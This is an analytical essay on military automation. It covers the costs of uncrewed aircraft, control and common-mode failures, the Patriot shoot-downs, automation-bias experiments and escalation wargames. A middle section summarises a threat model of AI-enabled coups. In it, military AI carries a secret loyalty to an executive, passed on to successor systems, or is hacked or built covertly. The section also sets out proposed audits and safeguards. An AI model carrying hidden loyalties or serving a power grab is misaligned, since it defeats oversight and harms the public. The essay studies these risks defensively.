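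An aircraft can be expensive even without a crew. The MQ-4C Triton is an uncrewed navy aircraft that watches the ocean from high altitude for long periods. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts its software at $1.17 billion, or 6.8% of the total acquisition cost, which implies a total of about $17.3 billion. The 24 aircraft that GAO describes as deployed, in production or awaiting an upgrade would therefore cost around $700 million each, including development. Triton was never meant to be cheap enough to risk losing, but it shows how much range and sensors can add to the cost of an uncrewed aircraft.

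GAO also found that the MQ-25, an uncrewed carrier-based refuelling aircraft, was two and a half years late and that its unit cost had risen 4% in a year. Crewed programmes do no better. Both Virginia-class submarines the navy received in 2025 were more than three years late.

The collaborative combat aircraft are so far the best evidence against the sceptics. Officials once expected later batches to be more sophisticated and more expensive than the first, but DefenseScoop reports that the air force has since leaned towards cheaper ones. This evidence is limited because the programme is too young to have gone through the years of upgrades that made earlier drones expensive. The air force also buys the aircraft and the software that flies it under separate contracts, so the $30 million price may not cover everything needed for combat. The full price of the second batch, including software,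 will be a better test when compared with its range and payload.

### What the services want to buy

A military might keep its crewed aircraft even if uncrewed ones were clearly cheaper. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution and Julia Macdonald of the University of Denver studied more than a century of American uncrewed weapons for their book *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025). They used interviews, doctrine and historical records, according to *The Rise of Unmanned Warfare*, a summary of the book. At a Hoover Institution event, Schneider said that service identity was "the number one reason why we buy some technologies over others". She meant how the army, navy and air force see themselves and how they think future wars should be fought, which is mostly with crewed platforms. She added that a belief that new technology revolutionizes war also shaped what the United States bought.

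Histories like this can show what officers argued more easily than what they would have bought if they had cared only about cost. The 2027 budget illustrates the difficulty. Air Force Times' *Air Force dubs MQ-9 the MVP of Epic Fury* (2026) reports that air force leaders praised the Reaper after the Iran war, and that Representative John Garamendi complained that their budget "doesn't follow that passion". He contrasted $1.4 billion for collaborative combat aircraft with $7.4 billion for F-35s and $5 billion for the F-47, a new crewed fighter. His first figure appears to cover only research. Military Times' *From prototypes to production* (2026) gives about $2.37 billion including purchases. The imbalance is still large, but it could come from attachment to crewed fighters or from reasonable doubt about an aircraft that has never been used in combat.

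The Autonomous Warfare Command could weaken the services' control over such choices. Its approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than you do. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named the project to create it after Agincourt, where English longbowmen beat a larger French army in 1415, though Vincent notes that France still won the war. Schneider and Macdonald also cite the longbow, but they emphasise its price. A knight's equipment cost about £32 in the thirteenth century, while a well-equipped archer in the early fifteenth could buy his for £1 6s 8d, so a ruler could arm many more men.

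Schneider and Macdonald argue that uncrewed weapons can reduce political and economic costs, but that reducing one tends to raise the other. Political costs are the backlash leaders face at home over casualties, or abroad over a strike that goes wrong. Reducing them takes precise sensors, secure links and remote crews, which are expensive. Reducing economic costs means building simple machines in large numbers and leaving more decisions to software, which gives up some control. They therefore favour using cheap uncrewed systems alongside crewed forces to wear the enemy down, and doubt the value of autonomous jets built for dogfighting. Their argument would look weaker if the collaborative combat aircraft proved cheap, hard to shoot down and closely controlled all at once.

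### Where cheap aircraft can take over

Cheap aircraft do best where a job divides into many small tasks near a friendly base. One example is defence against the Shahed, an Iranian attack drone that costs roughly $30,000. The United States had been shooting Shaheds down with million-dollar missiles fired from fighters. Small Wars Journal's *The MQ-9 Gets Cheaper Teeth* (2026) describes a Reaper drone shooting down aerial targets that year with laser-guided rockets costing $25,000 to $40,000 each. A Reaper can wait for hours where Shaheds are likely to pass, and its low speed matters less against a slow target. But F-16s can fire the same rockets, so most of the saving on each shot comes from the rocket rather than from removing the pilot.

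Decoy, jamming and reconnaissance flights suit small aircraft too, because none needs a heavy bomb load. Hamilton, in *Comparing the Cost-Effectiveness of Expendable Versus Reusable Small Air Vehicles*, recommends considering reusable drones for all three. The US Navy is developing Orca, an uncrewed submarine about the size of a railway carriage, to lay mines. It could take over this dangerous, repetitive job from crewed submarines without having to do everything else they do.

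Reusable aircraft also have to compete with munitions. If the chance of loss is *q* per sortie, an aircraft lasts 1/*q* sorties on average, which is 500 at a loss rate of 0.2% but only five at 20%. Hamilton found that a small reusable drone is far cheaper to use than disposable ones after a few sorties, unless losses stay high for a long time or recovering the drone is expensive. In an earlier RAND study (2012), he compared a new strike aircraft carrying 20,000 pounds of weapons with long-range cruise missiles launched from a converted airliner. Relying on missiles alone cost more in wars lasting about ten days or more. That study looked only at cost, not at whether the aircraft would survive. Against very strong air defences, a military might therefore replace some crewed aircraft with missiles rather than uncrewed platforms.

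Heavy bombing over long distances is the hardest job for cheap aircraft to take over. Ten aircraft carrying 2,000 pounds each could match the load of Hamilton's strike aircraft, but a single large bomb might be too heavy for any of them. Each would also need its own engine, sensors, maintenance and place to land. More range requires more fuel and a larger airframe, which raises the price. A shorter-range aircraft has to either fly from bases closer to the enemy, where missiles can destroy it on the ground, or refuel in the air. The air force has requested $3.9 billion in its 2027 budget for 15 crewed KC-46 tankers, or $260 million each. If a $30 million uncrewed jet needs one of those tankers to reach its target, the mission still puts a crew at risk, and *o* should include the tanker's share of the cost.

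## Whether automation gives leaders more control or less

Automation probably gives leaders more control over their forces on an ordinary day but less when something goes wrong, because one bad order or software fault can affect every machine at once. It also changes which people leaders have to trust. Control could influence whether a government fields these weapons, since it might pay extra for a force that always obeyed or reject a cheap one that it couldn't control.

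### Machines that do as they are told

Armies work hard to get tired and frightened people to carry out a plan. Drawing on his experience leading American soldiers in Afghanistan, Salinas (2024) writes in *Will Fearless and Tireless Robots Lead to More Terrifying Wars?* that attacks stall and defenders surrender long before a unit is physically unable to fight, and that some people freeze. Machines would not desert, mutiny or stop to evacuate their wounded. They would drive past the burning wrecks of other machines and stop only when programmed to.

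Leaders now learn much of what happens in a battle from people who may want to hide their mistakes. Records from automated weapons would let leaders check those accounts, but only afterwards, and only if they trust whoever keeps the records.

Obedience is less useful when the order doesn't say what the leader meant. An automated patrol aircraft ordered to sink missile boats would still be following its orders if it sank one full of rescued ferry passengers.

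Leaders can also lose control to an enemy who breaks into the software or forges their orders. A recall order may also arrive too late. If the aircraft listens for messages only once an hour to avoid detection, it may keep sinking boats for most of an hour after a ceasefire. Designers could make it stop attacking whenever it lost contact, but an enemy could then stop it with a jammer, as with collaborative combat aircraft that fly home when they lose their link.

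### One fault in a hundred machines

A common-mode failure is one fault that disables or misdirects every machine sharing the same software or design. Suppose 100 human operators each have a 1% chance of making a serious error on a given day, independently of each other. On average one of them will err each day, and ten or more almost never will. Suppose instead that 100 machines run the same software, which has a 1% chance each day of meeting conditions that make it fail. The average is still one failure a day, but no machines fail on 99 days in 100, and all of them fail together on the remaining day.

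| | 100 independent operators | 100 machines with one shared fault | Five software versions, 20 machines each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99% | 95% |
| Chance of ten or more | About 1 in 13 million | 1% | 5% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | Effectively zero | 1% | 1 in 10 billion |

The machines are much safer than the operators if a single mistaken attack could start a war, because the operators make at least one error on 63% of days. The operators are safer if a government could explain away one mistaken attack but not a hundred. Using five versions of the software nearly rules out a failure of the whole force, but makes it more likely that some part of it will fail.

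These figures exaggerate the contrast between people and machines. Operators who share the same training and intelligence reports will often make the same mistake. Machines with the same fault may not all meet the conditions that trigger it, and engineers who find the fault can fix it everywhere, provided they do so in time. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American Patriot air-defence system had a timing error that grew the longer its computer ran. Specialists had already written a fix, according to Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), but didn't treat it as urgent because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long without restarting it. A Patriot battery then failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks.

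### What the Patriot crews saw and did

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, which waits for an operator's approval before firing, and an automatic mode, which fires unless an operator stops it. Early in the 1991 air war, computers directed the batteries' responses and soldiers had no part in the decision to fire, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. Units later switched to manual control. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that the army still came out of the war with too much faith in the automatic mode. Hawley, an army psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, had warned about this in 1992.

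In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles shot down a British Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both men aboard. The crew's screen had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

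British investigators listed eight contributory factors in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Tornado's identification system had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit didn't display. The Patriot computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just the kinds Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture. The army had also trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. American investigators concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

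Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In early April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare, but either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were still in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile, but hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

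Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference. The Washington Post's *Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the military's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Both accounts could be true because, according to Ding, Patriot radars operating close together could create false missile tracks while following the same aircraft. Either way, people in three places accepted the same error, so they did not provide three independent checks.

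Between the two shoot-downs, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 Patriot engagements, apparently including this one, while Hawley counts two in 11.

The F/A-18 pilot died partly because the same words meant "prepare" in one mode and "fire" in another. The crew of the destroyer *John S. McCain* had a similar problem in 2017. Their navigation system was in a backup mode that let several stations take over the steering, and they lost track of which station controlled which propeller. The ship hit an oil tanker and ten sailors died.

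Ding argues that leaders lose this kind of control years before a battle, when contractors design the software with little input from the people who will use it. Training exercises had shown that Patriot had trouble identifying friendly aircraft, but the army and its contractor, Raytheon, had not fixed the problem. This doesn't excuse the choices made in 2003, but leaders who want control over automated weapons have to pay attention to how the weapons are designed as well as to the orders they give.

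After the second shoot-down, the air force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. The rule restored leaders' control of the weapon but made it much less useful, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get approval. In Hawley's view, it effectively took Patriot out of the fight.

### Whether a supervisor is a safeguard

People in the chain of command could have prevented both Patriot shoot-downs. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, may be one reason they didn't. In the Texas National Security Review podcast interview *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Horowitz gave the example of people treating an algorithm that is right 80% of the time as if it were right 90% or 95%. He said the problem becomes harder to manage as algorithms improve, because people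 have more reason to trust them.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, responded to such advice. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their visible features. After five practice rounds, they classified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in training. The researchers randomly made the recommendation right or wrong, and participants could change their answer.

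When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer. That chance peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that learning more helps them judge it better.

The result is weaker evidence of misplaced trust than it looks, because the changed answers include cases where the advice was correct. The participants also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser.

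A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), looked at good and bad advice separately. The researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets switched to the AI's answer an estimated 8% of the time when it was wrong, against 18% for the public. Military training may explain the difference, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after the public did.

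Neither experiment closely resembles the job of supervising Patriot in automatic mode. The participants made their own judgment before they saw the advice, and nothing happened unless they acted, whereas a Patriot operator sees the computer's classification first, and the system fires if the operator does nothing. Kahn and colleagues note that their design couldn't measure failures to act, which are the main danger when a person's job is to stop a machine.

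How much a supervisor helps depends on the share of wrong attacks they stop in time. If a machine makes a wrong attack in 1% of engagements, a supervisor who stops 90% of these reduces the rate to 0.1%, while one who stops 10% reduces it only to 0.9%. A fault shared by many machines makes the job harder. If 100 machines pick wrong targets at once and the supervisor needs 20 seconds to review each, reviewing them all takes about 33 minutes. A switch that halted all of them would be faster, but the supervisor would first have to recognise that the fault was shared. The switch would also halt any machines working properly.

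Hawley thinks people are very bad at this kind of monitoring. The general who asked for his review of the shoot-downs described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that a supervised weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

People can also get it wrong when the machine is right. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Its Aegis system correctly tracked the aircraft's climb, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Ding points out that the display gave the altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. An engineer had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for adding that information. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly overruled a warning system in 1983, but a military can't count on having someone like him on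 duty.

Armed forces could measure how well crews prevent mistaken attacks by inserting false targets into ordinary shifts without warning. They could record how many of these attacks the crew stopped in time and how many real threats it wrongly let through. A crew that rarely stops attacks on false targets is not controlling the weapon in practice, even if it has formal authority to stop them. The army added incidents like those of 2003 to Patriot training, but Hawley reported in 2017 that the training was still too short and that crews still made similar mistakes in tests.

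Commanders also decide how much error a supervisor should accept. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to review targets from Lavender were probably wrong. They attribute the way Israel used the program to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. If they are right, the operators were carrying out their superiors' policy on risk.

### Soldiers who refuse

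A leader may also want control over the armed forces to use them at home. Salinas notes that American soldiers learn they don't have to follow unlawful orders, whereas an automated force would fire on protesters if programmed to.

Troops who refused orders have sometimes changed the outcome of a political crisis. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the leadership replaced him and carried out the crackdown anyway. Even so, the possibility of refusal can restrain a ruler who doesn't know in advance who will obey.

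The political scientist Heather Roff made a related argument in 2016 on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. Rulers stay in power partly by rewarding the people who keep them there, including the police and soldiers who carry out repression. A ruler who could automate repression would no longer have to reward those people or fear their discontent. Roff accepted that governments would still need other institutions, and that people might eventually rise up anyway.

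A reader replied that a ruler could get some of this benefit from remotely operated machines. The operators would be fewer than the police they replaced, and they would work unarmed in a few buildings, where a small number of armed loyalists could watch them. Digital records would show who had hesitated. So moving people out of the vehicle may already weaken the check, even if a person still makes every decision to fire.

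### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) develops this worry in the most detail. Anyone who wants to seize power by force now has to persuade soldiers to take part, or at least not to interfere. Military rivalry pushes governments to replace soldiers with autonomous systems, perhaps in a hurry. Someone who gained control of those systems could attempt a coup without human supporters. They wouldn't need the whole force, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other units stayed out of the way.

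Forethought describes four ways to get such a force:

- **Through the chain of command.** Developers train the machines to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't settle which comes first. The head of state then gives an illegal order.
- **Through a secret loyalty.** An executive at an AI company has the software built to serve him or her, and it behaves normally until it receives the order.
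- **By hacking.** A group with much better cyber capabilities than anyone else takes over some machines and disables others.
- **By building a new force in secret.** AI designs and produces the weapons, so there are few human workers who could raise the alarm.

The proposed safeguards include rules that military AI must obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. Independent auditors would examine the models, their training data and their code for hidden loyalties. AI companies would have security that works even against their own senior executives. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but expects some to be harder to remove than others.

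The argument depends on AI much more capable than that of early 2025, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. Ground robots are still a long way from that, and coup plotters usually have to take and hold buildings full of people. Automating aircraft and ships would therefore remove less of the check that human personnel provide than automating infantry and police. Automated aircraft could still help a coup by keeping loyal troops from reaching the capital.

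Buying from several suppliers has the same drawback as using several versions of the software. If each of five suppliers has a 1% chance of hiding a loyalty in its machines, the chance that at least one does is about 5%. Using five suppliers is safer than using one only if a fifth of the force can't win by itself, which depends on whether someone orders the rest to resist in time.

The most difficult safeguard is making machines refuse illegal orders. It would restore the check that soldiers provided, but many leaders want machines because they expect them to obey. Emil Michael complained that Anthropic's software might refuse during a fight. Forethought acknowledges that in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what the law is. Whoever wrote the rules for refusal would then have some influence over who governed. An enemy might also learn how to trigger a refusal.

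### Who holds the codes

A ruler who replaces unreliable soldiers with machines still depends on the people who write the software updates, load the fuel and missiles, and keep the codes that authenticate orders. These people could stop the ruler from using the force by refusing to work, and some could take control of it themselves.

| People | If they refuse to work | If they turn against the ruler |
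|---|---|---|
| Holders of the command codes | Orders stop at once | They can give orders to every machine that accepts the codes |
| Programmers and suppliers | Faults build up over weeks or months | They can hide instructions in an update that reaches every machine with that software |
| Depot crews | Machines stop once they run out of fuel or weapons, or break down | They can disable or tamper with the machines they handle |
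| Operators of communications networks | Orders and updates may not arrive | They can cut off the force, but can't command it unless they can also forge orders |

Because there are fewer of these people than there were soldiers, a ruler can pay them more and watch them more closely. But a conspiracy among them also needs fewer members, so fewer people might give it away. Many may work for contractors or foreign suppliers, outside the ruler's chain of command. Ukrainian drone crews, for example, had no say over the Starshield speed restrictions that stopped their missions.

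Technicians are also a weaker check on the ruler than soldiers are. Soldiers can refuse an order to fire when they receive it. A strike by a depot crew has little effect on machines that are already fuelled and armed, and a coup or a massacre may be over in a day. Such a strike matters more to a ruler who has to use force for months.

Splitting the command codes can reduce the risk from any one holder. Suppose an order needs codes from any three of five people, and a rival has an independent 10% chance of bribing each of them. The chance of bribing at least three is under 1%, compared with 10% if one person held the only code. The ruler can also still give orders if two of the holders are dead or out of reach. But the five may know and influence each other, and splitting the codes doesn't protect against the programmers who write the software that checks them.

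A ruler could try to automate the technicians' work as well, but would then depend on whoever controlled the AI that did the maintenance and programming. In Forethought's scenario of a secret loyalty, an executive uses AI systems that build their own successors to pass the loyalty from one generation to the next until it reaches the military.

Automation therefore seems more likely to move the loyalty problem to a smaller group than to solve it. Its appeal to a ruler might depend on whether he fears the army or the technicians more, so it is unclear whether autocracies would automate first. No government has yet relied on an automated force to stay in power, so the evidence will have to come from how rulers manage the first ones. Many rulers who fear a coup already put relatives in command of important units and set up rival forces to watch the army. If they began to do the same with the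 code holders, software teams and depots, it would suggest that they saw technicians as the new threat.

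## Whether removing crews makes escalation more likely

Even a government in full control of its machines can end up in a war it didn't want, because its rival also decides how a clash develops. Leaders may send uncrewed platforms to places where they wouldn't risk a crew, which would lead to more clashes. They may also retaliate less when nobody dies, so fewer of those clashes would escalate. There is some evidence for both effects, but not enough to show which is larger.

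### More clashes, but a smaller chance that each one grows

The expected number of escalations is the number of clashes multiplied by the chance that each one grows. Suppose two rivals patrol a strait with crewed aircraft and have two clashes a year, each with a 25% chance of growing into a wider fight. They can expect 0.5 escalations a year, or one every two years. Uncrewed patrols that cause ten clashes a year, with a 5% chance each, give the same result. All the figures here are invented:

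| Patrols | Clashes per year | Chance that each grows | Expected escalations per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| Uncrewed | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Uncrewed, and the rival shoots more often | 20 | 5% | 1.0 |
| Uncrewed, and leaders lose patience after repeated losses | 10 | 8% | 0.8 |

If a clash is one-fifth as likely to escalate without crews, uncrewed patrols are safer as long as clashes increase less than fivefold. Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, argues that drones make conflict more frequent but escalation less likely. He describes drone incidents as "new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to the MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. Shooting down a drone is more forceful than a diplomatic protest but much less serious than killing a pilot, so two rivals can fight at that level without going further.

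The number of disputes and the chance that each one escalates also affect each other. A rival that expects no retaliation for shooting down drones has less reason to hold back, and repeated losses may eventually provoke the retaliation that one loss did not. In 2015 Defense One published a more pessimistic argument that an arms race in AI weapons would increase both. Past arms races are uncertain evidence for this, because countries that already expect a war tend to buy more weapons.

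Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use a similar multiplication to study how smaller wars could draw in great powers. They multiply the rate of such wars by the chances that great powers join on opposing sides, that the conflict then escalates, and that attempts to calm it fail. They expect AI to shorten the time for decisions, which could make conflicts harder to calm even if the number of clashes stayed the same. They estimate only the direction of each change, not its size.

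A government's restraint after losing a machine is also weak evidence of how it would respond if a machine killed its people. If an uncrewed patrol aircraft sinks a missile boat with 30 sailors aboard, the sailors' government has no obvious reason to be more forgiving because the aircraft was empty. The 5% figure is therefore plausible only for clashes in which only machines are lost. If one side automates and the other doesn't, many clashes will still kill people.

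### What officers recommended after losing a drone

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested whether military planners retaliate less when the aircraft they lose has no crew. The study randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team acted as an American planning staff and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a crisis between two fictional countries, Dakastan and Katunia. Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, an American ally, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. Four teams were told that they had lost an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three that they had lost a crewed MC-12 and the four people aboard.

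All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, while none of the four that lost a drone did. If three teams would have recommended a strike whichever aircraft they lost, random assignment would have given the crewed aircraft to exactly those three only 1 time in 35. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although seven teams are too few to estimate the size of the difference.

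The discussions suggest why the teams behaved differently. Players joked about the Predator, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." After the loss of a crewed aircraft, an army colonel said, "The gloves are off," and two teams planned to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies. Still, three of the four drone teams worried that a weak response would damage America's reputation. One planned to escort future drones with fighter jets and threatened to use force after another attack. The escorts would put pilots within reach of the missiles that had shot down the drone, so a mild response to one loss could make the next clash more dangerous.

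Everyone aboard the crewed aircraft died in the wargames, so the results couldn't show whether players were responding to the deaths or to the presence of a crew. Lin-Greenberg separated the two effects in a survey of 158 American officers. He varied whether the aircraft had a crew and, if it did, whether the pilot died, was rescued or was captured. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

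The players were all Americans, and none played an elected leader, who might worry more about public anger. They responded to a written scenario with no opposing team, so Katunia never reacted to what they did. The Predator was also old and cheap, costing just over $4 million, compared with $17 million for the MC-12. One officer said losing an extremely sensitive aircraft might justify sending special forces or carrying out a strike. A country might therefore respond more strongly to the loss of a large uncrewed warship. The experiments concerned remotely operated aircraft, so no team had to explain why its own software had opened fire.

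### Drones lost over Hormuz, the Black Sea and Poland

Real incidents mostly fit this pattern, though each has other possible explanations. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The comparison is unusually good because the incidents involved the same countries and were only weeks apart.

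On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4, a large surveillance drone worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian radar and missile sites, then called them off. He said he had learned that about 150 people might die, which was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the absence of a crew with preventing a wider war, and Trump himself said that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". But he also said he stopped the strikes only about ten minutes before they were due. Because the loss of a drone nearly led to an attack on Iran, a very low estimate of the risk of escalation would be hard to defend.

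Iran may have chosen to shoot down the drone partly because it had no crew. An Iranian commander said his forces had decided not to shoot down an American aircraft flying nearby with 35 people aboard. If this is true, using a drone made it easier for a clash to start, though the clash was also easier to stop because the drone had no crew.

Six months later, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States blamed an Iranian-backed militia, bombed its bases and then killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. The same president faced the same rival and retaliated much more strongly after one death than after the loss of a $130 million aircraft. The militia's repeated attacks and the storming of the American embassy compound in Baghdad also influenced him, so the contractor's death doesn't explain the whole difference.

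The March 2023 incident over the Black Sea began less deliberately than the Iranian one. Two Russian fighters harassed an American MQ-9 Reaper and dumped fuel on it, and one then struck its propeller, according to the US military. The operators brought the drone down in the sea. Russia denied hitting it. The United States protested, released video and continued its surveillance flights, but did not retaliate with force. This is weaker evidence than the Iranian case that the absence of a crew encourages restraint, because the United States was already determined to avoid a direct war with nuclear-armed Russia and might have held back even if a crew had been aboard.

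In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine, and NATO fighters shot some of them down. Nobody died. Poland asked its allies for formal consultations, and NATO sent more aircraft and air defences to its eastern border. Nine days later, according to Estonia, three crewed Russian MiG-31s spent about 12 minutes in its airspace. NATO fighters intercepted them but didn't fire. Russia denied both targeting Poland and entering Estonian airspace. NATO was more willing to shoot at the aircraft with nobody aboard, though the incidents weren't equally threatening, since the drones had flown much further into allied territory and some were potentially armed. Neither incident led to a wider fight.

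### How a RAND wargame got out of hand

In the wargame behind RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a conflict did not stay small just because only machines had been lost. The game was set in a future in which China dominates East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance its power, and every side has AI and autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring.

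The Japanese Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes how the game unfolded:

1. The United States launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI decision-support system, with little effect.
2. Japan and the United States held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands and made their ships' missile defences fully autonomous. China watched but did nothing.
3. China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans couldn't see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
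4. China began attacking shipping with submarines and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. Japan and the United States sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, and China shot some down.
6. Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
7. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets. The damaged fleets withdrew, and the game ended with the United States considering an attack on Chinese aircraft carriers.

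Wong said the first deaths "really raised the temperature", which fits the evidence that leaders care more about people than machines. But the Japanese and American players killed the submarine's crew after losing only machines, which none of Lin-Greenberg's drone teams were willing to do. This may be because his teams lost a single Predator, while Japan faced a campaign against its shipping. If so, removing crews makes escalation less likely after an isolated incident but does little to prevent it when a rival keeps attacking something important.

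RAND also compared who made decisions with who was in danger. China left many decisions to machines but still had people aboard its submarine, so its moves were hard to interpret and its losses hard to accept. Japan and the United States kept more decisions with people and put more machines at risk. RAND considered their arrangement less likely to lead to escalation, though it let China take the initiative. On this account, the riskiest arrangement is to automate the decision to attack while crews are still aboard. A navy could easily pass through that stage if it upgraded its software faster than it replaced its ships.

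RAND concludes that the speed of autonomous systems caused inadvertent escalation in the game, meaning escalation that neither side's leaders intended. The sequence above shows confusion and a willingness to attack empty vehicles more clearly than speed, since people had time to respond at several points. The study was exploratory and had no matching game with fewer autonomous systems, so it can't show that automation caused the outcome. Different players might also have ended the crisis after the failed blockade.

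In early 2023 CSIS ran a more controlled set of crisis games, which randomly varied how far a rival great power had adopted AI. *Algorithmic Stability* reports that this had no observable effect on the players' strategy. The games tested how people respond to uncertainty about a rival's AI, not what happens when two sides' machines fire at each other. Using AI players could allow far more games, but a 2026 article in War on the Rocks argues that researchers need to calibrate the AI players first.

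### A flash war, step by step

In a "flash war", automated forces react to each other so quickly that a fight spreads before people can stop it. Scharre took the name from the stock market's flash crash. Some of the necessary technology is already in use. CNAS's *Are AI-Powered Killer Robots Inevitable?* (2020) describes armoured vehicles that detect an incoming rocket and fire at it before the crew know it is there. These systems only intercept the rocket, and a flash war would also need machines with permission to attack whoever had fired it.

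Suppose countries A and B are in a crisis and both patrol a strait with automated platforms. A has uncrewed aircraft, while B has uncrewed boats and a crewed missile battery on the coast:

| Time | What happens | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One of A's aircraft points its targeting radar at a boat to identify it | A rule against using targeting radar except in an attack |
| 3 seconds | The boat's software treats the radar as the start of an attack and fires a missile | A rule to hold fire until someone else shoots |
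| 40 seconds | The missile destroys the aircraft. A second aircraft, under orders to defend the patrol, fires at the boat | A rule to shoot only at incoming missiles, not at whoever fired them |
| 100 seconds | The boat sinks. B's battery, in automatic mode, fires at the second aircraft | An automatic pause after the first loss, until an officer lifts it |
| 150 seconds | The second aircraft goes down. A's remaining aircraft fire at the battery | A requirement that a person approve any attack on a target with people aboard or nearby |
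| 210 seconds | The missiles kill ten of the battery's crew | Nothing: the first people are dead |
| 10 minutes | Officers on both sides reach their defence ministers | Only the leaders' restraint |

Each machine correctly followed an order that sounded defensive when someone wrote it, and the fight started without any leader choosing it. Either government could have prevented the deaths by itself, A by restricting its use of radar or B by telling its boat to wait.

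War is slower than share trading in one respect, because missiles take time to arrive. Here an alert officer with a working data link would have about three and a half minutes to intervene before anyone died, and longer if the platforms were further apart. But the link might fail, and the officer would have to recognise the pattern from the first few shots, whereas an automatic pause doesn't depend on the link or the officer.

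Suppose a platform appears to be under attack. Let *f* be the chance of a false alarm, *W* the harm from starting a fight by mistake, and *L* the loss from waiting if the attack is real. The platform should hold fire when *fW* is greater than (1 − *f*)*L*, or when *f* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *W*). If *W* is 1,000 and waiting risks one uncrewed aircraft worth 1, the aircraft should wait whenever the chance of a false alarm is above 0.1%. If waiting also risks a crew, and the government values their lives and the aircraft at 50, the threshold rises to about 5%. Taking the crew off an isolated patrol aircraft therefore justifies holding fire at a lower chance of a false alarm.

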